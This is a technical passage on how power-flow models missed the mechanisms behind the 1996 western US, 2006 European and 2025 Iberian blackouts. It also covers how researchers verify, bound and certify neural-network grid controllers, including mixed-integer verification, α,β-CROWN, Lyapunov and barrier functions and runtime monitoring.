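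- **Voltage control on the lower Columbia.** The team added the limits and slow controls of the hydroelectric plants there. Some other plants nearby were holding a fixed power factor (a fixed ratio of reactive to active power) instead of supporting the voltage.
- **Consumption.** The standard model assumed loads whose power falls in proportion to the voltage. On a hot Saturday, many of the real loads were air conditioners and irrigation pumps. Their motors keep drawing nearly the same power when the voltage dips, so the team added motors to the model.

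With these changes, the simulation came close to the recordings:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic control raised generation | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

All five changes concern how equipment behaves over seconds and minutes. The team reported no error in the grid's layout and took the pre-disturbance flows from control-room data. An accurate power-flow model of the western grid would therefore have had the same gaps.

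The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team adjusted the loads to improve the fit. They did this because the simulated swings were still better damped than the real ones after the first four changes. The assumption about motors was plausible for a hot day, but nobody had measured the mix of loads.

Two models can reproduce the same failure and imply different remedies. Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech had reproduced the growing swings without motors, by assuming that more of the load drew constant power. They concluded that loads and generator excitation controls mattered most, and that retuning the stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented the instability. Kosterev and colleagues replied that Powertech had chosen its load model without regard to what consumers were using. Their own simulations indicated that more capacitors in the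 north could have prevented the outage. In Powertech's model, adding a capacitor at one northern substation changed the damping only from −3.2 to −2.7 per cent.

Measurements had given some warning. John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who also commented on the paper, calculated that damping fell that day from 8.4 per cent in the morning to 3.7 per cent after a line tripped at 14:52 and 3.5 per cent after the outage at 15:42. He proposed using such measurements during operation to guard against model errors. He also noted that a working group had reported most of the modelling problems years earlier.

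#### Why a power flow cannot detect the instability

Grid2Op can represent the early part of this event, in which a line opens and its power shifts to other lines and overloads them, but it would have kept the overloaded lines in service too long. Under the 2026 competition rules, a line with a loading of 1.15 stays in service for fifteen minutes, whereas one of the overloaded lines in this event sagged into a tree after about five.

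A power flow cannot calculate the oscillation itself. If the equations dx/dt = f(x) describe how the grid changes over time, a steady state is a solution of f(x) = 0. To find out whether the grid stays there, engineers linearise the equations around that state and calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Each oscillation corresponds to a pair of eigenvalues σ ± iω, and the state is stable only if no σ is positive. A power flow finds the steady state but does not calculate the eigenvalues, so it cannot distinguish a stable state from an unstable one.

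In Grid2Op, a controller could therefore bring the grid into such a state and receive credit for another five minutes of survival. This is less certain for the exact conditions of 10 August. Kosterev and colleagues thought a voltage collapse or a loss of synchronism would probably have followed even without the oscillations, and the power-flow calculation might then have produced no solution.

### Germany, November 2006

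On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line so that a new ship could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. It had planned the outage for 01:00 the next morning, but the shipyard asked for it three hours earlier. According to *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the official report by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's operators, E.ON Netz analysed the new time the day before. But it informed the neighbouring operators, RWE and TenneT, only at 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce the scheduled exports to the Netherlands.

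Shortly before switching off the line, E.ON Netz calculated the flows on its grid and found that they exceeded no limits. Its staff then assumed, without a calculation, that the grid would be N-1 secure after the switching. RWE did calculate this for its own grid, and found it highly loaded but secure. After the switching, E.ON Netz's grid and some of the lines to its neighbours no longer met the N-1 criterion.

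The switching raised the flow on the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's, by more than 600 MW. The two companies had different settings at their ends of this line:

| | E.ON Netz's end | RWE's end |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
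| Protection trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know that the protection at the other end of the line would trip at 2,100 A. RWE said it had supplied its settings in a regular data exchange, with the last update in 2003. It also mentioned them in a phone call about twenty minutes before the line tripped.

Shortly after 22:05, the current rose above RWE's alarm value, and RWE asked E.ON Netz to act urgently. The dispatchers decided to join two busbars in the Landesbergen substation, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 A. They did not calculate the effect. According to UCTE's later simulations, the current rose by 67 A instead. The line tripped two seconds after the dispatchers joined the busbars.

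#### How joining two busbars can overload a line

Suppose 300 MW flows from east to west through a substation with two separate busbars, A and B. In the DC approximation, power divides between parallel paths in inverse proportion to their reactance, the main obstacle to alternating current on a high-voltage line. The lines have these reactances, in arbitrary units:

| | Line from the east | Line to the west | Total |
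|---|---|---|---|
| Through busbar A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Through busbar B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

While the busbars are separate, the two paths have the same total reactance, so each carries 150 MW. When an operator joins the busbars, all the power meets at one point, and its split from there depends only on the western lines. The line from B has half the reactance of the line from A, so it carries 200 MW and the other 100 MW. If the line from B has a limit of 180 MW, its loading rises from 0.83 to 1.11 times that limit.

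Joining the busbars would be a good way to relieve the western line from A, but it is the worst thing to do for the western line from B. In a network with dozens of lines around the substation, operators can't reliably tell from experience which case applies, but they can find out in seconds by calculating the power flow.

The law and E.ON Netz's own procedures also required German dispatchers to try switching (topology actions) before redispatch. By 22:07, redispatch would have taken too long anyway.

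#### What a simulation could have prevented

This event supports the case for tools that simulate an action before anyone carries it out. Grid2Op's power flow represents the effect that the dispatchers misjudged. The greedy controller tested by van der Sar and colleagues, for example, would have calculated a higher loading after joining the busbars than after doing nothing, and would have rejected the action. This assumes that its model also covered RWE's grid and had the right flows and switch positions. UCTE recommended that operators simulate the effect of their remedies numerically and run N-1 calculations regularly during operation.

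The simulator would have predicted what happened next less reliably. The trip setting of 2,100 A corresponds to a loading of 1.05. Under the 2026 competition rules, a line at that loading stays in service for fifteen minutes, so a controller trained under these rules could learn that a short overload of this size is harmless.

A distance relay tripped the line. This device divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. During a short circuit, the voltage falls and the current rises, so a low ratio normally indicates a fault, and a lower ratio indicates a closer one. But a very heavy flow also lowers the ratio, so the relay may trip a line that has no fault.

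Over the next fifteen seconds, lines across much of the continent tripped, first because of high currents and then because the voltage at their ends collapsed. The European grid split into three parts, which lost synchronism with each other. The western part was short about 9,000 MW of power, and its frequency fell to about 49 Hz within eight seconds.

Small generators then made the shortage worse. Many wind farms and combined heat and power plants were set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz, and about 60 per cent of the wind generation in the western part tripped. In total, the western part lost about 10,900 MW of generation. Roughly 17,000 MW of consumption had to be disconnected to restore the balance, most of it by automatic protection. More than 15 million households lost their supply, but this load shedding prevented a blackout of the whole continent.

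In Grid2Op, a cascade of this size would almost certainly end the episode, so the simulator would correctly count it as a failure. But Grid2Op does not calculate frequency, so it could not show how the generators that tripped as the frequency fell nearly doubled the amount of consumption that had to be disconnected.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors and calls it the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

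#### Why the voltage rose

A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Per phase, its net production is roughly

Q = B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are properties of the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, while its production stays the same. Lightly loaded lines therefore supply surplus reactive power, which raises the voltage unless something else absorbs it.

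Shortly after noon, the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to damp oscillations between Iberia and the rest of Europe. The procedure damped them but also reduced the loading of some lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. A controller that scores actions by line loading alone, as many Grid2Op controllers do, would score the lower loadings as an improvement.

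Spain had several ways of absorbing the surplus, but none worked well enough:

- **Shunt reactors**, coils that absorb reactive power, have to be switched by hand in Spain. Operators had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- **Conventional power stations** were supposed to adjust their reactive power to control the voltage. Some did not follow their reference values as closely as the rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and failing to comply had no economic consequences.
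- **Most renewable plants** operated at a fixed power factor. A solar park that absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, whatever the voltage. When such plants quickly cut their output, they therefore pushed the voltage up. EPRI (2025) notes that plants had been required for many years to be capable of controlling voltage, but that Spain had not used this capability.

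Bialek (2026), an academic analysis of the blackout, adds that transformers deliberately delay correcting the voltage to avoid unnecessary operations. It stresses that the rise in voltage was not a surprise. The operators' tools and rules failed because the available equipment could not respond quickly enough.

Spain's voltage limit also left little margin for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. But generators in Spain were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. The grid could therefore be within the operator's limits and yet only a few kilovolts away from losing power stations.

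#### From one disconnection to the next

The first large disconnection came when overvoltage protection tripped a transformer in Granada that connected several renewable plants to the grid. The main events followed within 24 seconds, according to ENTSO-E:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
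| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All AC lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and triggered the overvoltage protection of more plants. Small solar installations on houses disconnected too. The lost generation also reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

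The automatic defence was designed for a different kind of emergency. As in 2006, it disconnected consumers when the frequency fell, but this also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects two popular explanations, that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia. ENTSO-E's findings are consistent with this, since they concern how plants controlled voltage and when they disconnected.

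Many of the plants' protection settings did not match the official requirements or the needs of the grid. This is a problem for any model, because modellers who do not know the actual settings will normally assume the required ones. The voltage measured on the transmission grid also may not show how close a plant is to disconnecting. In Granada, the protection responded to the voltage on the 220 kV side of the transformer, not the voltage on the 400 kV grid.

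The Spanish operator, REE, described a similar case before the collapse, in which transformers supplying the railway tripped on their low-voltage side while the transmission voltage was within its range. REE suggested that the transformers' owner had adjusted them too slowly, but it has an interest in this explanation because its own handling of voltage was under investigation. Checking transmission voltages alone would not have revealed the problem, whoever was at fault.

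#### What the simulator would show

Grid2Op's AC power flow could have shown that voltages were high before the first disconnection, and a controller could have read them. But its standard set-up would have made the grid look safer than it was. Generators in a power flow normally hold a target voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, whereas most of Spain's renewable plants did not respond to voltage. High voltage does not disconnect anything in the simulator, so the chain of disconnections could not have started. Controllers in the competition also cannot switch reactors.

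More detailed protection rules alone would not be enough. The 24 seconds in the table are less than a tenth of one five-minute step. A controller that observes the grid once per step could have acted before the first disconnection, but its next chance would have come after the collapse. To protect against such an event, the controller has to keep the grid out of states from which a cascade can start, or rely on faster automatic devices.

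### Checking models against recorded events

Engineers can find some of these errors before they cause a blackout. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the usual procedure. Engineers choose a recorded disturbance, reconstruct the power flow just before it, simulate the disturbance, and compare the result with the recording. The data come from phasor measurement units (PMUs), synchronised meters that take many readings per second. Allen and Kosterev warn that a model can become less accurate as equipment and loads change, because many small errors accumulate.

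After 1996, the western utilities also began to require performance tests of power plants. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), plant owners have to update these tests at least every five years. Kosterev and colleagues report that operators reduced a transfer limit by 150 MW for the summer of 1997 because they did not yet have a good model of the DC line.

Loads are harder to test than power plants because they consist of millions of devices that nobody controls centrally. In *System Model Validation*, Kosterev (2013) expects that load models will never be as accurate as generator models. Engineers can tune load models to explain a past event, but the models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". The dispute over the 1996 outage illustrates this. Engineers have to test a model's predictions against events they did not use to tune it.

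#### Solar plants that did not behave like their models

Solar parks, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. An inverter's response to a fault depends largely on its software and settings. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has investigated a series of events in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output.

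In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on several transmission lines, and one fault led to the loss of about 1,200 MW of solar generation. Some inverters had calculated a very low frequency from the briefly distorted voltage and disconnected, although the grid's frequency was close to normal. Power-flow calculations for the grid before and after the fault would not have predicted this, because the lines could carry the power. Even a dynamic simulation would have missed it without a model of how the inverters measured frequency.

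In May 2025, NERC issued an alert, at the highest of its three levels, about the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. It reported that it could not reproduce the events in its studies using planners' models. The problem therefore extends beyond a few badly configured plants. A planner may run the correct simulation on the correct grid and still get the wrong answer, because the model supplied for a plant does not match the equipment on site.

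#### What the failures imply for learned controllers

The same procedure can test the model behind a controller's training environment or safety filter, provided the model describes a real grid. The competition grids are test networks, so there are no recordings of blackouts or near misses on them. An operator that builds an environment for its own network can replay past disturbances in it and measure the model's errors. The operator would need to know those errors before setting a filter's safety margin.

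But the three failures do not show how a learned controller would have acted, because human operators were in charge each time. Software could have caught some of their mistakes. A controller that simulated its actions, for example, would probably not have joined the busbars at Landesbergen. In 1996, a controller might have kept the flows to California lower and so avoided the oscillation without any information about damping, or it might have raised them because the lines had spare thermal capacity.

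These three well-known disasters show that a correct power-flow calculation can miss an entire mechanism of failure, and more training in the same simulator would not prepare a controller for it. They cannot show how often operators draw wrong conclusions from their models, because nobody investigates in the same detail the many days when the calculations were right.

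## What has been proved about learned grid controllers

Researchers have proved that some neural networks for grid operation keep their outputs within stated bounds for every input in a range. They have also shown that frequency controllers built to a simple rule stabilise a simplified grid whatever they learn in training. Where a proof is too hard, researchers can test a controller on random samples and bound its probability of failure. These methods do not yet seem to work for controllers that reconfigure a large grid under AC power flow, as the leading ones in Grid2Op do. Each proof also applies to a set of equations, so an operator relying on it has to check how closely the grid follows them.

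### Checking every input in a range

A test on 5,000 operating points shows how a neural network behaves at those points. Verification covers all the points in between as well. For a network f, an input region X and a set F of acceptable outputs, the aim is to prove that

f(x) ∈ F for every x in X.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) verified neural networks for power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, which they believe was the first such study. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A yes-or-no variable for each neuron represents which case applies, so the search for the worst input becomes a mixed-integer linear program that a standard solver can solve exactly.

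Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's neural networks label operating points as safe or unsafe. On a 9-bus grid, the inputs were the output of two generators and a wind farm and the demand of one consumer, and "safe" meant N-1 secure in the DC approximation. One network labelled 97.8 per cent of the test points correctly. They calculated that, starting from the lowest generation and demand, all four inputs could vary by up to 32.7 per cent of their ranges before the network stopped labelling points as safe. But when they sampled the grid model, they found that the safe region ended at 31.7 per cent. The calculation was correct, and it proved that the network labels some unsafe points as safe.

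The labels were less reliable on a larger grid. A neural network trained on a 162-bus system, with AC power flow and five possible line outages, labelled 3,757 test points safe, but 609 of them (16 per cent) were unsafe. An exact map of the region that this network labels safe would therefore be of little use to an operator.

The choice of labels also determines which dangers a proof can cover. For a 14-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis labeled an operating point safe only if, after each outage on their list, the power flow stayed within limits and small swings died away. They checked the swings by calculating eigenvalues, which a power flow calculation does not include. A neural network trained on such labels can therefore learn about the kind of instability that broke up the western American grid in 1996, as long as the dynamic model behind the labels is right, which the standard model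 of that grid was not.

Exact solving becomes slow as neural networks grow. One calculation on the 9-bus grid took 473 seconds for the original 150-neuron network, but about 2 seconds after the researchers had set 80 per cent of its weights to zero and retrained it. For a 400-neuron network on a 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer within 50 minutes for the full version and took 22 seconds for the thinned-out one.

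### Faster tools that calculate bounds

Newer tools calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output instead of its exact extremes. Take a network of two neurons that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 1. If a tool bounds each neuron separately, it finds that each can reach 1 and concludes that y is at most 2. This is true but too pessimistic, because the two neurons cannot both be at their maximum. Linear bounds avoid the problem by keeping x in the formula:

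ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2, so y ≤ 1.

In larger networks some pessimism remains, so the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each one separately. The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, and it handles formulas that combine a network with the equations of the system it controls. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that the bounds were still too loose when the time ran out.

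*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses α,β-CROWN on grids of up to 793 buses. Optimal power flow is the search for the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits, and the paper's networks predict the solution from the demand. The input region contains every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. The paper also adds fast bounds to the training, so the networks learn to reduce their worst violations.

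The table shows how far predicted voltages could fall outside their permitted range, as a share of the nominal voltage. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found in the samples and the proved bound.

| Grid | Trained with bounds: largest violation in 5,000 samples | Trained with bounds: proved upper bound | Ordinary training: proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
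| 118 buses | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

Training with bounds tightened them a lot, although the figure of 53 times the nominal voltage mainly shows how loose they were before. The remaining bounds are still far too wide for operation. On a 400 kV grid, 0.35 corresponds to 140 kV, whereas in Spain the permitted voltages were within a few kilovolts of those at which power stations disconnected. When Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, they mean that they obtained a bound for each type of limit, not that the networks respect every limit.

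On the 57-bus grid, the predicted currents provably stay within the line limits for every demand in the range. However, these currents are calculated from the voltages that the neural network predicts, and those voltages imply slightly different loads from the ones it received as input, so the proof concerns a grid state that does not quite meet the actual demand. The average mismatch at individual loads was 1.6 per cent of active power on the 57-bus grid and 15 per cent on the 793-bus grid.

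A second design avoids this mismatch. The network predicts only the generator settings, and a conventional power-flow program calculates the rest of the grid's state, so the result meets the given demand exactly. But that program repeats its calculation until the numbers settle, and the bounding tool cannot handle such a loop, so Giraud and colleagues could bound the generator settings but not the line currents or the voltages away from the generators. They plan to look for guaranteed bounds on the power-flow solution.

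The calculations are practical on grids of this size. Giraud and colleagues limited the search for a worst case to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, and some bounds would probably tighten with more time. On the 793-bus grid, adding bounds to the training of the voltage-predicting network raised the training time from 20 to 28 hours. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) objects that using such tools to decide which networks to adopt is computationally demanding and overly pessimistic, because the worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than the average. That objection is fair when estimating costs, but a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case, so pessimism is a problem only where the bound is loose.

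### Why switching is harder to verify

The networks of Giraud and colleagues work with one fixed set of connections. A topology controller changes the connections, which also changes the equations that a tool has to bound.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. Optimising this choice directly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, even with simplified power-flow equations, so a fast neural network is attractive. They asked how many consumers could lose their supply because of the network's decisions. They set up a contest in which an attacker picks the demand and fire risks that lead the network to its most harmful decision, and a defender then redispatches the generators to keep as much demand supplied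 as possible.

Chevalier and colleagues could solve this contest only approximately. The defender works with relaxed equations, which can only make its task easier, and the search for the worst input may stop at a case that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The result is therefore a lower limit on the damage. If the method finds a case that loses 200 MW of supply, the true worst case loses at least 200 MW and possibly much more. This makes the method useful for finding failures, but it cannot show that there are none. In their tests, on grids of up to 118 buses, it always found worse cases than random sampling did.

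A full proof is difficult for topology control, partly because n switchable lines have 2ⁿ combinations of open and closed lines, each with its own power-flow equations. A tool that bounds continuous ranges can treat these combinations together only by allowing lines to be partly open, and including these impossible states loosens the bounds. A controller that picks the highest-scoring action may also open a different line after a tiny change in one measurement, so nearby grid states can lead to very different flows.

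AC power flow also makes a proof harder because its equations multiply voltages by currents and may have several solutions or none. Large grids contain very short connections between buses, where a small voltage error means a large current error. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, an error of 1 per cent of the nominal voltage becomes a current error of about 50 times the base value. A proof for a whole day also has to cover all the states that earlier switching decisions can lead to.

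A short list of permitted topologies makes the problem much smaller. If a controller may open at most three of nine busbar couplers, there are 130 combinations, and checking each against 100 outages gives 13,000 cases. At 100 seconds per case, a single processor would need about 15 days, but many processors could share the work, and the result would stay valid until the grid changed. TenneT introduced its fixed shortlist of strategies to help its operators, but the shortlist would therefore also make it easier to prove something about the strategies' use.

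### A frequency controller that is stable by design

A designer can restrict a neural network's form so that every version of it has the desired property, instead of checking the finished network. This works well for frequency control, in which batteries, solar parks and other plants with inverters adjust their output within seconds.

Let w be the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value. In the simplest model, a single equation describes the whole grid:

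M·w′ = −D·w − u(w)

Here w′ is the rate of change of w, and M is the inertia, which slows any change in w. D describes how strongly generators and consumers counteract a deviation without the controller, and u(w) is the power that the controller takes out of the grid (or adds, if u is negative). M and D are positive.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing. A suitable one is V = M·w²/2, which resembles kinetic energy. Its rate of change is

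V′ = M·w·w′ = −D·w² − w·u(w).

If w·u(w) is never negative, then V′ ≤ −D·w², so V decreases whenever w is not zero. The condition means that the controller never pushes the frequency in the wrong direction. As long as it holds, the proof applies regardless of the network's size, weights or quality of training. Since D·w² equals 2(D/M)·V, the deviation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dt/M). With D/M = 0.1 per second, it halves within seven seconds.

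When a power station disconnects, a lasting imbalance p appears on the right-hand side of the equation. The frequency then settles at a value w* for which D·w* + u(w*) = p. Pushing in the right direction is no longer enough, because a controller whose response weakens as the deviation grows could create several such values. Repeating the proof with V = M·(w − w*)²/2 gives

V′ = −D·(w − w*)² − (w − w*)·(u(w) − u(w*)).

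The last product is never negative if u is monotone, meaning that a higher frequency never leads to a smaller u.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, prove the corresponding theorem for a grid with many buses. Each bus i has a phase angle θ_i, which changes at the rate w_i, and

M_i·w_i′ = p_i − D_i·w_i − u_i(w_i) − Σ_j b_ij·sin(θ_i − θ_j),

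where the sum is the power flowing to neighbouring buses and b_ij depends on the line between them. Suppose that every u_i is monotone, that the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, and that the equations have a steady state. The theorem then states that this steady state is unique and that the grid returns to it exponentially fast after a disturbance. Each controller needs only the frequency at its own bus.

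The researchers build monotone networks by adding up ReLU neurons that become active one after another as the frequency deviation grows. The weights keep the total slope from becoming negative, so no verification tool has to run afterwards. Training for a 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators took 1,080 seconds on one graphics processor. On average over varied starting conditions, the resulting controller reduced a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort by 11 per cent compared with the best linear controller.

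The theorem also does not require exact values for M, D or the line data, which is rare among proofs about grids. But it relies on the form of the equations, which leave out line losses and reactive power, hold every voltage constant, and assume that the controller measures and acts without delay.

Cui and colleagues state that the grid returns to its steady state from any starting point at which the angles meet the 90-degree condition, however large the frequency deviations. That claim seems too broad. If the frequencies in two regions differ enough, their angles soon drift more than 90 degrees apart, and beyond that point the Lyapunov function V no longer has the properties the proof needs. The proof does cover starting points close enough to the steady state for V to keep the angles within the limit. This gap matters when regions lose synchronism, as in 2006 and 2025.

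#### What a delay does to the proof

Suppose that measuring the frequency and changing an inverter's output take T seconds together. Let D be zero and take the simplest monotone controller, u = k·w with positive k. The controller now reacts to the frequency of T seconds ago:

w′(t) = −(k/M)·w(t − T)

V changes at the rate −k·w(t)·w(t − T). This rate is positive whenever the frequency deviation w has the opposite sign from its value T seconds earlier. The controller is then still correcting a deviation that has already reversed, so it pushes the frequency further from its nominal value.

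At the limit of stability, a swing continues at constant size. Substituting w = e^(iωt) gives

iω = −(k/M)·e^(−iωT).

Both sides have the same size only if ω = k/M, and as the delay T increases, their phases first match when ωT = π/2, a quarter of a cycle. The grid is therefore stable as long as k·T/M is below π/2, or about 1.57.

With k/M = 4 per second, the longest tolerable delay is 0.39 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, k·T/M is 1.2 and each swing is 44 per cent as large as the one before. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, k·T/M is 2.0 and each swing is 1.9 times as large. The controller is the same in both cases and meets the theorem's condition.

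A positive D raises the tolerable delay, and removes the limit if D is at least as large as k. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the slope of u, and a learned controller with k/M = 40 per second and D = 0 would tolerate a delay of only 0.04 seconds. Cui and colleagues included a model of the frequency-measuring device in their simulations, so their tests cover some delay even though the proof does not. A designer could limit the slope during training, once someone has measured the delay.

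### Staying within limits

A stable grid can still settle at a dangerous frequency. Suppose a grid with D = 500 MW per hertz loses 1,500 MW of generation, and its controller can add at most 500 MW. D has to make up the remaining 1,000 MW, so the frequency settles 2 hertz below nominal. This state is stable under the theorem of Cui and colleagues, which allows controllers with limited output. But on the European grid in 2006, many wind farms disconnected at half a hertz below nominal.

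To prove that a limit holds, engineers use a barrier function B. B is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Along every path of the system, B must satisfy B′ ≥ −α(B), where B′ is its rate of change and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can then approach zero but not fall below it, so the system never enters an unsafe state.

For a limit of half a hertz, B = 0.5² − w² is a natural choice. At the lower limit, the condition requires the frequency to stop falling. In the example, D offsets 250 MW at that point, so the controller has to supply the remaining 1,250 MW. The operator can therefore use the barrier condition to work out how much reserve the guarantee needs, which the stability theorem does not specify.

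### Certificates learned from samples

For a grid with many generators and realistic equipment, it may be impossible to write down a Lyapunov or barrier function by hand. Researchers can instead train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. Usually, a verifier searches for states where the certificate breaks its conditions, and researchers add these states to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the verifier finds none. The conditions have a form that α,β-CROWN accepts, for example that the Lyapunov function V is smaller at the next step than it is now for every state in a box.

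Verification is difficult when a grid has many variables. An introductory example by Li and colleagues has two variables, whereas the simplified New England grid has an angle and a frequency for each of ten generators. If the verifier cannot finish, researchers can instead test the certificate on simulated trajectories and make a statistical claim about it.

Suppose a tester checks N new, independent trajectories and all of them satisfy the conditions. If the true share of violations were larger than ε, the chance of this result would be less than (1 − ε)^N. With N = 3,000 and ε = 0.1 per cent, that limit is just under 5 per cent, so the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that at most one trajectory in a thousand violates the conditions. The formula does not apply to the training trajectories, because training adjusts the certificate until it fits them.

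The same calculation applies to the 14-bus network studied by Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, although it is a classifier and not a certificate. It labelled none of 1,485 unsafe test points as safe, so with 95 per cent confidence it mislabels at most 0.2 per cent of unsafe points. This rate is an average over equally spaced combinations of generator outputs, almost 99 per cent of which were unsafe. In their 9-bus example, the errors lay close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and a heavily loaded grid operates near that boundary. The error rate in operation could therefore be much higher.

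Cui and colleagues also trained a controller without the monotone structure, using 600 rounds of 800 simulated trajectories. Its average cost settled at a low value, as the monotone network's did, but in later tests the controller produced large, unstable oscillations. The training trajectories lasted only two seconds and began close to the steady state, so even a perfect record on them would have shown only how the controller behaves in the first two seconds after a small deviation.

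A statistical certificate can support a case for unsupervised operation but not a safety guarantee, because it allows for a small share of failures.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Most of the states a full proof has to cover will never occur. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore proposes checking the certificate while the system runs, and only for the states it could reach soon.

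Checking a certificate along one trajectory takes far fewer test points than checking it across the whole state space. If 100 points are enough to cover one variable, a grid needs 10,000 for two variables and 10⁴⁰ for twenty, but a single trajectory through the same space still needs only about 100. The future trajectory is not known exactly, but a monitor can calculate a region that is certain to contain it for a short time ahead and check the certificate there.

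Henzinger and colleagues proved that an "all clear" from the monitor is reliable when the calculated region contains every state the system can reach in the time considered and the verifier gives the correct answer for that region. Each check must also finish before the next observation. If observations arrive every ε seconds and the system needs h seconds of warning, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds. The monitor needs no information about how the controller works.

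If the monitor observed a grid every five minutes and the fallback took fifteen minutes to carry out, each check would have to cover 25 minutes and finish within five. As with a safety filter, the predicted region would also have to include the states that could follow each outage on an agreed list. For processes as fast as the Spanish collapse, the observations would have to be many times more frequent and the response many times faster. Henzinger and colleagues tried their method on a satellite approaching another object in orbit, a problem whose equations of motion are far better known than the behaviour of a grid's consumers.

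The results of Giraud and colleagues suggest that local checks, which cover only a narrow range of demand, could help in some designs. When they narrowed the range, the proved bounds on violations shrank almost to zero for the network that predicts generator settings. For the network that predicts every voltage, the bounds stayed large even over very narrow ranges, because the later calculations of currents and power loosen them. A designer who intends to verify a network during operation therefore has to choose a structure whose bounds become small over narrow ranges. The grid also needs a safe fallback for when the check fails or does not finish.

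### Which assumptions an operator can measure

All these proofs replace a question about a controller with questions about the grid. An operator can answer some of them with measurements:

| Assumption in the proof | What an operator can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and generation stay in the verified range | Whether each measurement and forecast lies in the range | What the controller does outside it |
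| The controller acts within a certain delay | The time each plant takes to respond to a test signal | Delays when communications or equipment fail |
| Inertia M is above a minimum | How fast the frequency falls after a known loss of generation | Inertia at other times, when other machines are running |
| D is positive | The frequency deviation that remains after a known loss, once the controllers' share is subtracted | Behaviour of consumers in rare conditions |
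| Voltages are constant and lines have no losses | Actual voltages and losses | How large a departure the proof tolerates |
| Test samples resemble future operation | How well they match past records | Events missing from the records |
| The equations include every process that matters | How well they reproduce recorded disturbances | Processes that no recording has captured |

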